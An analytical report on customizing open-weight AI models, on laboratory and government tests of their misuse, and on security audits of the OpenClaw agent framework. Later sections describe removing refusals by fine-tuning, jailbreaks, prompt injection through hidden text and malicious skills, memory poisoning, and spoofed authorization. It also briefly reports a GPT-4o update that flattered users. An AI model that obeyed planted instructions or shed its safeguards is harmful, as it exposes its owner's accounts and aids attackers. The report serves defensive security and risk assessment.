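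Ai2's best version scored 49.5%. The project's headline cost of $2,000, or 40 days of work for one graphics card, is what it took to overtake earlier models whose data and code were fully public. The best version probably cost more, because it used 25,224 examples from the larger teacher model. Even at the smaller teacher's prices, those examples would have cost $2,300 to $4,700.

These figures exclude the small team's salaries, its failed experiments on 32 graphics cards, and the cost of training Qwen and GLM. A company that only wanted a good general coding agent could have used a better model for free. Mistral's Devstral-Small-2, which has 24 billion parameters, scored 50.0% under the same conditions and 68.0% when allowed to read much longer inputs.

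A better reason to train a model is to specialise it. Shen and colleagues trained separate versions of Qwen on 8,000 trajectories from each of three large open source projects, at about $1,300 per project. On Django, a tool for building websites, the student solved 52.2% of the problems and its teacher 51.2%. The student also scored slightly higher than its teacher on the mathematics program Sympy, but six points lower on the documentation program Sphinx. The researchers have low confidence that the student matches its teacher, because the difference is within the noise. They are much more confident that examples from the target project help more than general ones.

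Two things limit how far this result applies to a private company. When the input limit was doubled for both models, the student fell behind its teacher on all three projects. All three projects are also public, so their code was probably in Qwen's training data. A company's private code would be new to the model, which might make specialising more valuable or more difficult. Ai2 had no private test to check this.

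### Reinforcement learning, and practice inside OpenClaw

A model trained by distillation is seldom much better than its teacher. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, but it costs more. Shen and colleagues compare SERA with two projects that used reinforcement learning to train the same base model, Qwen 3-32B. SkyRL-Agent used 4,601 hours on H100 graphics cards, or $9,202 at $2 an hour, and reached 39.4% on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE used 9,180 hours, or $18,360, and reached 42.2%. SERA scored higher than both for less than $1,400.

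The comparison is a little unfair to the other two, because SERA learned from a teacher model that already scored 50.5% and that someone else had paid to train. A developer at the frontier, with no better model to copy, would have to pay for reinforcement learning.

Yu and colleagues, of Columbia University, Dartmouth College and Microsoft Research, ran the experiment whose setup is closest to the agents people run at home. They started with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token. They generated everyday tasks, such as reading email or updating a helpdesk ticket, partly from popular skills on ClawHub. They first trained the model on 892 successful trajectories from MiniMax-M2.5, a larger Chinese open-weight model. They then used reinforcement learning on eight Nvidia B200 cards to train it on 343 tasks in several frameworks, including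 OpenClaw.

They tested the result on ClawEval, a benchmark for agents of the OpenClaw type, with three attempts at each task:

| Model | Succeeds in all three attempts | Succeeds at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 14.3% | 39.8% |
| After fine-tuning on trajectories | 21.7% | 52.1% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 31.7% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, as downloaded | 30.4% | 49.7% |
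| MiniMax-M2.5, the teacher | 47.2% | 65.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.8% | 80.8% |

Fine-tuning mostly increased the number of tasks the model could do at least once. Reinforcement learning added only four points to that measure but ten to the stricter one, so it mainly made the model more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do. A home agent needs reliability most, and a few hundred practice tasks raised it by nearly half. Even so, the trained model completed fewer than a third of the tasks consistently, and Yu and colleagues found that it still recovered poorly from errors.

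Two other comparisons make the result less impressive. Qwen3-Coder, which anyone can download, did nearly as well on the stricter measure with no extra training. ClawEval also runs the model in a simple loop rather than in OpenClaw. On QwenClawBench, which does use OpenClaw, the trained model scored 33.7% to Qwen3-Coder's 24.3%, but reinforcement learning added less than two points. Nearly all the improvement there came from copying the teacher, the cheaper and simpler step.

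*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains the model while its owner is using it. After each action, a second model rates the action based on what happened next. A reply such as "Thanks, looks good" raises the rating, and asking the same question again lowers it. Some replies also contain a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first". The system turns the correction into a short hint, adds it to the original request, and trains the model towards the answer it would have given with the hint.

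In tests, the agent adapted to a user's preferences within about ten sessions. But the users were simulated, and real people are less consistent and may not comment on most of what an agent does. If the method works outside the laboratory, it will complicate oversight, because a safety test of the model would be little help in predicting how it behaves after its owner has used it for another month.

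### Renting the training: Tinker and Inkling

Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, sells a service called Tinker that lets customers train an open-weight model by writing a few lines of Python. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) explains that Tinker schedules the work, assigns graphics cards and saves intermediate versions of the model. It trains low-rank adapters, according to Product Hunt's *Tinker*, and so needs little memory for each customer. Customers still have to supply the data and practice environments, and know what a good result looks like.

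In July 2026 Thinking Machines released an open-weight model, Inkling, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion for each token. The company, quoted by Willison, said Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". It recommended the model as a base for customization because it can handle images and audio, reasons with relatively few tokens and works with Tinker. Brodsky's *Inkling adds another name to open-weight AI* quotes an IBM researcher who thinks that the ability to adapt a model may matter more in future than its size. IBM has a commercial interest in this view because it also publishes open-weight models for businesses to adapt.

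In *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), Hugging Face describes a trial in which its staff used reinforcement learning to train Inkling through Tinker. Their method also trains the model to predict what its environment will return, such as the output of a command, so it learns from failed attempts as well as successful ones. The trial shows that outsiders can retrain a model of almost a trillion parameters without owning the hardware. But it was a demonstration, so it provides much weaker evidence of how much a customer would gain than SERA's controlled tests do.

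A large custom model may cost more to run than to train. Inkling needs about 2,000 GB of memory at full precision and 600 GB in its 4-bit version. The 4-bit version of the smaller Inkling-Small needs 180 GB, and Hugging Face will host it for $22 an hour, or about $16,000 for a month of continuous use. That is more than five times the cost of SERA's largest run in the table above.

A company that runs a training service also has a chance to intervene. Tinker's customers send their data to Thinking Machines' computers, so the company could inspect it and turn a customer away. Nobody can do this when a person trains Qwen on their own machine.

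### What 170,000 derivatives are evidence of

People have published more than 170,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, according to 凤凰网. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August, Fortune (2026) reported. Constellation Research quoted Hugging Face's own count for that month as 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day. At that rate, Hugging Face's count would take about two years to reach Alibaba's, so the two must be counting different things. Alibaba may include models on other sites, such as its own ModelScope.

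Hugging Face's count of derivatives relies on uploaders to name the model they started from, and nobody checks whether the result is good or even different. A derivative may be a serious product, a student's first exercise, one of twenty trial runs, or a copy that somebody compressed without any training. If Hugging Face includes the 28,531 GGUF versions of Qwen, they alone make up nearly a fifth of the August total.

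*The ATOM Report* uses a stricter count that leaves out copies people have only converted for local use and models with five downloads or fewer. Spam still produced most of a spike in June 2024. By this count, Qwen was the base for 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Meta's share fell from a peak of 44% to 11% over roughly the same period.

These numbers suggest that more people now know how to fine-tune a model and that most of them start from the same family of models, but they are poor evidence of quality. The count also leaves out models that companies train on their private code, which may be the most valuable custom models, because those companies have no reason to publish them.

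### Whether making a model is still nearly impossible

Zhang (2026), in *The democratization of AI stopped at the wrong layer*, objects that it has become easy to use an AI model but "almost impossible to make one". This is false if making a model includes customizing one. As noted above, a few hundred dollars was enough to raise Qwen's score on real programming problems by 15 points. Zhang is close to right if making a model means pretraining it, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens.

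For a rough comparison, Inkling's developers trained it on 45 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, which gives 6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. An H100 card that sustained 400 trillion operations a second would need about 7.7 million hours. At $2 an hour, that is about $15 million for one successful run, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments. Ai2's team would have needed about 27 years on its 32 cards.

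Most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models, according to Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). The main exceptions were Inkling, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family and Arcee AI's Trinity-Large. This count somewhat overstates American dependence on Chinese models, because it includes models that companies had only compressed or converted to run on particular chips. AMD published many of these.

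Pretraining requires a good data recipe as well as money. Mozilla found that developers keep their recipes private, so an outsider with $15 million could not simply repeat what Alibaba did.

Data for customization is much easier to obtain. Ai2 published its 200,000 trajectories along with its code, and anyone can generate more with an open-weight teacher model. For a task like answering one company's tickets, the company's own records may be better training data than anything a large laboratory has.

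Practice environments are somewhere in between. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a technical report from the company Prime Intellect, describes a library for building environments, a public hub for sharing them, and isolated machines in which a model can run code as it practises. With such tools and automatic generation, a small team can make a few hundred tasks. However, automatic generation works best when a script can check the answer. It is hard to write a script that checks whether a reply to an angry customer was tactful, but a large laboratory can pay people to judge thousands of such replies.

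Expertise may now be the main obstacle. SERA's core team was one researcher, two engineers and two advisers, and they chose distillation partly because they considered reinforcement learning too difficult for a group that size. The team estimates that recent papers on reinforcement learning for coding agents average a dozen or more authors. Services like Tinker run the machines, but customers still have to recognize for themselves when the scoring script has a loophole or an improvement is just noise.

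So Zhang's objection holds for base models, but not for the custom models most organisations would want to make. Very many people can change what a model is good at, but its maximum capability depends on the few dozen organisations that train base models.

### Depending on someone else's base model

A custom model inherits nearly everything from its base, including its knowledge, the languages it handles well, and any flaws from training data that outsiders can't inspect. It also inherits the base's trained refusals, although further training can weaken them, sometimes by accident. The base's technical limits carry over too. Qwen 3-32B natively processes about 32,000 tokens at a time, and roughly a quarter of SERA's best-verified trajectories were longer than that, so Ai2 had to cut them short or leave them out.

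A licence change normally affects only new versions of a model. Apache 2.0 is irrevocable, so a company that built on a model under that licence can keep using it, though the next version may have different terms. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* lists Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in September, under Z.ai's own licence, while many other recent models use Apache 2.0. Companies that use GLM as a base or a teacher have to read the terms again with each release.

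If the developer stops releasing weights, a custom model's base stops improving. At Mozilla's estimated doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, after one year the custom model would have fallen behind them by a further factor of 2^(12/5.5), or about 4.5, in the length of task it could handle. More fine-tuning would recover some of this, but SERA's curve suggests that the gains soon become expensive.

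The company would then have to move to another developer's base model and repeat the training, as Cursor must for each new Kimi model. It could reuse its trajectories, environments and tests, and at SERA's prices the training would cost little, but it might not work as well. SWE-smith, an earlier method for training coding agents, brought Qwen 2.5-32B to 32.6% on SWE-bench Verified. With somewhat fewer examples, it brought the newer and better Qwen 3-32B to only about 25%, barely more than that model had scored without it. Shen and colleagues suspect that SWE-smith's designers had unintentionally tuned the method to the older model.

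Alibaba shows no sign of ending its open-weight releases. In early December, Qwen's Hugging Face page listed newly published weights for Qwen4. A company that lost access to Qwen could switch to Google's Gemma or Nvidia's Nemotron. Losing Chinese open-weight models altogether would be harder to work around, because developers who customize models use them as teachers as well as base models. GLM was the teacher for SERA, and MiniMax was the teacher for Yu and colleagues' agent. Even Thinking Machines, which could afford to pretrain its own model, used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the final phase of Inkling's training, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

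## Laboratory tests of misuse: whether safeguards last once weights are public

Training a model for a company's helpdesk can also make it stop refusing dangerous requests. No known method reliably prevents this once the weights are public. Researchers have therefore focused on how much harm an open-weight model could do without its refusals, and on whether a developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights.

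### What survives a download

A hosted model's safeguards include trained refusals, automatic filters, monitoring and account bans. Only the trained refusals are in the weights. A developer can publish a filter along with an open-weight model, but anyone can run the model without it, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). People have also fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to remove their refusals.

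A company can also withdraw a hosted model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have recalled gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released four months later, which soon had more than 3 million downloads a month.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how well refusals survive modification in 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of which other researchers had hardened against it. Each model underwent nine kinds of modification. For every model, at least one kind led it to give detailed answers to harmful requests while lowering its score on a test of general knowledge by no more than a tenth. The inventors of hardening methods often report that their models withstand thousands of steps of hostile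 training, but when other teams test the same methods, the best ones last several hundred.

Safeguards on hosted models also fail. Users find jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a refusal, and in February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that produces them even against the best-defended systems. But a company that discovers a jailbreak in its hosted model can adjust its filters for every user at once, and may have records of who used it. The developer of a downloaded model can't adjust the filters for everyone who has a copy, and has no records of who used the jailbreak.

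### Marginal risk

The danger from a model that never refuses depends on what it can do and how much that adds to what people can already do. Some of the models that Hossain and colleagues modified most heavily complied with every request but had lost much of their ability, so their answers would have been little use to a criminal.

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible. To measure it, researchers first make the open-weight model as dangerous as they can by removing its refusals and training it for the harmful task. They then compare it with closed models, to see whether a criminal would gain anything over jailbreaking a hosted one, and with earlier open-weight models, to see what it adds to the capabilities that are already public and that nobody can withdraw.

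Researchers also need a comparison without AI, because a search engine and a textbook may already provide most of what the model does. This requires human volunteers. They give two groups of novices the same task, let only one group use the model, and measure the difference in performance, which is called uplift.

Few studies do all of this. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most current evaluations don't measure models systematically against such baselines. Methods for measuring uplift are also unsettled. NIST, the American standards agency, has published draft guidance on them and is taking comments until February 2027.

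### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI made the comparisons with closed and open models before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They then acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods, and kept the resulting models private.

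Further training reduced the refusal rate to nearly zero without lowering general ability. The researchers also trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, using specialist data and a web browser. They trained another for hacking, using 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They compared these versions with three open-weight models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent the most a determined user could get out of it by jailbreaking.

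One biology test asked for long written answers about creating biological threats. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question. After the extra training, it beat OpenAI's baseline of about 20% for human experts. Counting only refusals would not have revealed this ability.

The modified model was still far worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that published papers leave out. It did worse than o3 on OpenAI's three other biology tests. On four more tests, which OpenAI ran with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. It was generally the strongest open-weight model in the study, but on most tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released.

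The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. Its gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and the model still scored below o3. The researchers also tried the models in five simulated networks, where an agent must chain several steps into an attack. Every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early.

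According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model did not reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI then published the weights.

OpenAI was judging its own product. It did not give the other open-weight models the same extra training, so the study probably exaggerates the lead of gpt-oss over them, which works against OpenAI. The choice of o3 as a comparison suited OpenAI better. The company was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, and a comparison with o3 could not show how close gpt-oss came to that level. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. The study compared the models with experts but did not test novices working with and without them, so it was a better measure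 of the model's knowledge than of how much it would help someone.

Wallace and colleagues themselves pointed out a problem with relying on marginal risk. If ten developers each release a model three points better than the last, each can truthfully report a small marginal risk, even though the tenth model is 30 points above the starting point. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommended assessing absolute risk as well. This was already a practical concern in 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the best models, open and closed, scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts on the tacit knowledge test.

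### What government testers found next

The cyber results quickly became outdated. General weakness as an agent held gpt-oss back, and developers have strong commercial reasons to fix that. The best evidence of their progress comes from UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Both run models as agents in simulated attacks.

In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

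OpenAI used different networks, so these results don't give a rate of progress. But a year earlier, no model in OpenAI's study, open or closed, could finish even the easiest network without hints. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. Real companies are usually harder targets than the institutes' test network, which had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers had deliberately included.

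K3 was much weaker at the most demanding part of the work, turning known flaws into working attacks. The institutes tested it on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It earned 32% of the available marks, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome. The best closed models did this for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

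Both open-weight models helped without being modified. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but never refused in ten tasks that required it to build an attack step by step. Defenders do the same work to test their own systems, which may be why developers have not trained the model to refuse it. Because the model so rarely refuses this kind of work, it hardly matters how easily an attacker could remove its refusals.

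Several of the institutes' results match an open-weight model with the closed model that performed about equally well:

| Evaluator and test | Open-weight model | Closed model at about the same level | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, overall ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
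| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The first row comes from CAISI (2026), which gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score. The difference between the two determines the model's chance of success, and a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro about 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. On the tests DeepSeek itself chose, its model had appeared only about two months behind.

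The gap between open-weight models and the best closed models on cyber tasks has narrowed. It was 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The institute describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same abilities without safeguards.

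That is a reasonable way to use the figure, but the real preparation time could be longer or shorter. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes the gap between release dates from the time attackers take to adopt a new model and the time before anyone carries out an attack with it. Attackers may be slow to switch, which would lengthen the preparation time. But the institutes measured the closed models' capability with filters turned off, and criminals who use the public versions have to get past those filters. For them, an open-weight model may be closer to the best available tool than the table indicates.

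Open-weight models are also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. Wallace and colleagues noted that someone privately searching published code for flaws could make hundreds of attempts, but an intruder who tried this on a live system would probably be noticed.

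CAISI's first evaluation of open-weight models from China, in September 2025, focused more on how easily outsiders could manipulate them. Using a common jailbreak, CAISI got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely to follow instructions that an attacker had planted in the material they were processing, a weakness that mainly endangers the agent's own user. In the announcement, which was partly political, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

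Open-weight models do not always have these weaknesses. In CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, none of the publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded, and jailbreaks often made the model's answers less detailed, though it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did. Resistance to jailbreaks helps a business that offers an open-weight model to the public, because its customers can only type prompts. It gives no protection against people who run the model themselves and can change its weights.

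### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Refusals are fragile because they leave the underlying knowledge in place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a model from acquiring that knowledge. They first had a language model list key terms from about 24,000 documents on biology with possible military or terrorist uses. A simple program then searched the training text for those terms. More than 90% of documents contained too few of them to be flagged and stayed in. In the full version of the method, a small classifier model read the flagged documents and removed those about dangerous biology. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document.

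The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some with the filter and some without. The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects, but no better than guessing on questions about dangerous biology, as long as they were not shown a list of possible answers.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of this training, over ten times as many as models with the best earlier defences. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid another defence.

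The attack took 17 hours on two graphics cards, or roughly $100 at $3 per card per hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not many, and that someone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good training material. The harmless research collection they used, with its accompanying tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous one would need rarer expertise. Finding material seems a plausible obstacle for a lone novice, but much less so for a government.

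Filtering also failed when the model could look things up. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did well, since they could still read and reason about biology. Adding a second defence to filtering, one that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this, but no defence in the study worked when the researchers combined the passages with hostile training.

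This is a serious limit for agents, because searching for documents is one of the main things they do. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little, because a person could use the same search tool without it. That is probably true when someone needs a single fact from a single paper. An agent that can find and combine a hundred papers might add much more, but their test did not measure that.

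Filtering does not always have such a clear effect. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training text for hazardous biology and roughly halved several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, and found no clear difference in biology. Later, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested a more precise method that removes individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject.

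Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about a thirtieth. Restoring the model's medical ability took 13 times as much text as it did after unlearning, a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, which is encouraging, but they also took less work to restore relative to pretraining. The largest model tested was tiny compared with Kimi K3, so nobody knows whether the method would still work at that scale.

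Results from specialised biology models are less encouraging. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models is effective and selective but may not last if someone trains the model further. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes such filters as a way to slow or deter attackers rather than block them, because public data can partly restore what the developer removed. Coding agents may reduce the time and skill needed to restore it.

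Filtering would also do little about hacking abilities, which worried the government testers most. Dangerous biology makes up a small part of the training text, and a model for office work does not need it. But hacking draws on the same skills as programming and finding bugs, so a coding agent that knew nothing about software flaws would be worse at its job. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive from defensive security skills as an unsolved problem.

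### How much it matters that a release is permanent

Supporters of open weights can fairly point out that criminals also misuse closed models. If a jailbroken closed model is better at hacking than any open one, publishing the weights of a slightly weaker model adds little for attackers who can already jailbreak. Openness also has benefits that misuse tests don't measure. UK AISI mentions private hosting and safety research that needs access to the weights, and it does some of this research itself.

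Closed models can also be misused, but only for as long as the company fails to stop it. A jailbreak may work for a week or a month, whereas an unrestricted copy of an open-weight model keeps working, and its owner can try as often as they like without anyone watching. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

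Mistakes in testing are also more serious when weights are public, because the weights can't be recalled. A test before release measures what a model can do with the tools and training methods available at the time. People may later build a better framework around the same weights or find a better way to train them. UK AISI did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. If a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than its tests suggested, the company can restrict it.

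But an old model also matters less as better ones appear. Few attackers would choose gpt-oss-120b now that they can download Kimi K3. If another developer is about to publish an equally capable model, withholding weights delays attackers' access only until then, perhaps by a few months. That delay helps cyber defence, since people can find and repair software flaws in that time. It helps less against biological threats, because vaccines and other defences usually take longer to prepare. The case for withholding weights is therefore strongest when a model would be the first open one with a dangerous ability and its competitors are far behind.

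Casper and colleagues also discuss releasing a model in stages, so that problems can emerge while the developer can still respond. Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3. It opened the model as a hosted service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They published preliminary results on July 23, which left Moonshot four days to reconsider.

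## Code audits and attack tests of agent frameworks

Refusals and filtered training data protect the public from people who misuse a model. Honest users face a different danger, because an attacker who takes control of their agent can use their files, passwords and accounts. In the first months of 2026, security researchers reported hundreds of flaws in OpenClaw's code, and criminals uploaded hundreds of malicious skills to its registry. Most of the published tests predate OpenClaw 2.0, which came out in August, so some of the weaknesses they found may be gone.

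### Why the design is exposed

The agent that sorts invoices reads email from anyone who knows the address, has access to private data, and can send messages and run commands. These abilities are much more dangerous together than separately. An ordinary mail program only displays a hostile message, but an agent might follow the instructions in it, because the stranger's text enters the same context as the owner's instructions.

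Older software had a related problem. Computers keep programs and data in the same memory, and attackers learned to disguise a program as data and get the computer to run it. Operating systems now mark parts of memory as data that must never run. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) point out that language models have no reliable equivalent, because they receive both instructions and information as text. All four frameworks they examined, OpenClaw and three similar ones, put trusted and untrusted text into a single context.

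A framework can still check what the model tries to do. But some safety rules in these frameworks are only text in the model's context, which later text can override. These rules can also disappear. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, lists "instruction amnesia", in which an instruction is lost when the framework compresses a long conversation to save space.

### The main kinds of attack

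To carry out a prompt injection, an attacker only needs a way to get text into what the agent reads. A web page can contain white text on a white background, which a person doesn't see but the model reads. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes less obvious routes. Slack channel details, error log headers and folder names all ended up in the model's context, and OpenClaw's developers had not considered that someone might write instructions there.

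One agent can also pass a prompt injection to another. OpenClaw lets one session send messages to another, and it used to store these messages as if the owner had typed them. An attacker who influenced one session could therefore give instructions to another. The maintainers fixed this by labelling such messages with their origin.

Attackers can get in more easily through malicious skills, because the owner installs them. OpenClaw adds a skill's instructions to the agent's context with the same authority as the owner's. According to Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, a malicious skill can then act through accounts the agent is already logged in to, without exploiting a software flaw.

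An attack lasts longer if it poisons the agent's memory. An injection in a web page normally affects one conversation, but an agent that saves a false statement in its notes will read it again in later ones. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) reports tests of this on a live OpenClaw agent with several closed models. The models accepted the planted notes in 87.5% to 100% of attempts. Once the notes were in place, attacks on an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 89.2% of the time. Attacks were least successful when they altered the files that define the agent's identity and the agent used Claude Opus 4.6, which carried out the harmful action in 33.1% of cases, compared with 10% without the alteration.

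Attackers do not need to deceive the model to exploit an exposed server. Some owners leave OpenClaw's gateway, which receives its messages, open to the internet. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, report that the journalist Brian Krebs found hundreds of administration pages that revealed passwords and keys. Counts of all reachable installations are much higher. CyberDesserts' blog post *OpenClaw Security Risks* (2026) mentions 135,000 exposed installations in February and 63,070 live ones in March. The two figures may come from different methods, and neither shows how many of the servers an attacker could have entered.

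In early versions of OpenClaw, even owners who kept the gateway private could be attacked. Clicking a malicious link could make OpenClaw send its access token to an attacker, who could then control the agent and run commands on the owner's computer.

### What 470 advisories show

A security advisory is a notice that describes a flaw in a program, usually along with its fix. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted all 470 advisories that people filed against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026, by the part of the system in which the flaw occurred:

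| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connects the other parts and checks who may give orders | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channel adapters | Receive messages from Telegram, Slack and other apps | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | Decides which shell commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | Carries out the model's tool calls | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container | Isolates tools from the rest of the computer | 39 | 8.3% |
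| Plug-ins and skills | Installs and loads add-ons | 28 | 6.0% |
| Context window | Holds the text the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Three other parts | Link to the host computer, the model provider and other agents | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway and the channel adapters account for just over half of the advisories. The gateway also has the most serious ones, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high. Most of the flaws are ordinary programming mistakes in handling permissions, and they would be dangerous whichever model the agent used.

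Prompt injection may be a serious problem even though few advisories concern the context window. People file advisories about flaws a programmer can fix, such as a folder name that reaches the model unchecked. Nobody can fix the model's general tendency to follow the wrong text, so that tendency leads to few advisories however often attackers exploit it.

The same mistake recurred across OpenClaw's channel adapters because each one checked separately who could give the agent orders. Owners list the people whose orders the agent will accept. For the chat service Nextcloud Talk, OpenClaw accepted a sender if either their permanent account number or their display name was on the list, but anyone can change their display name. A stranger who adopted the name "alice" could therefore command an agent that trusted Alice. Suwansathit and colleagues found 13 advisories of this type in February alone,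 across adapters for Telegram, Discord, Google Chat and other services. For Telegram, OpenClaw's developers had written an automatic test to confirm that matching by username worked. The fix reversed the test, which now confirms that OpenClaw blocks messages that match only by username.

The command policy was weak in a different way because it checked the text of a command rather than what the command would do. For example, it banned one option of a sorting program by its full name, but the program also accepted a shortened form of the name, which was not on the banned list.

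The researchers conclude that OpenClaw's developers wrote each part as if its inputs came from friendly sources, and that no single checkpoint covers the whole path from a message to a command. For example, three flaws around the gateway together let an attacker run any command on the owner's computer, though none was rated critical. Two of them let a caller choose the address to which OpenClaw connected and sent its access token. The third let anyone with the token change the list of approved commands.

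Suwansathit and colleagues argue that repairing one part at a time does little against such chains. That seems too pessimistic about known chains, since fixing the third flaw alone would have broken this one. Their argument is more convincing for unknown chains, because as long as each part does its own checks, a new feature can combine two mistakes that are harmless on their own into a serious one.

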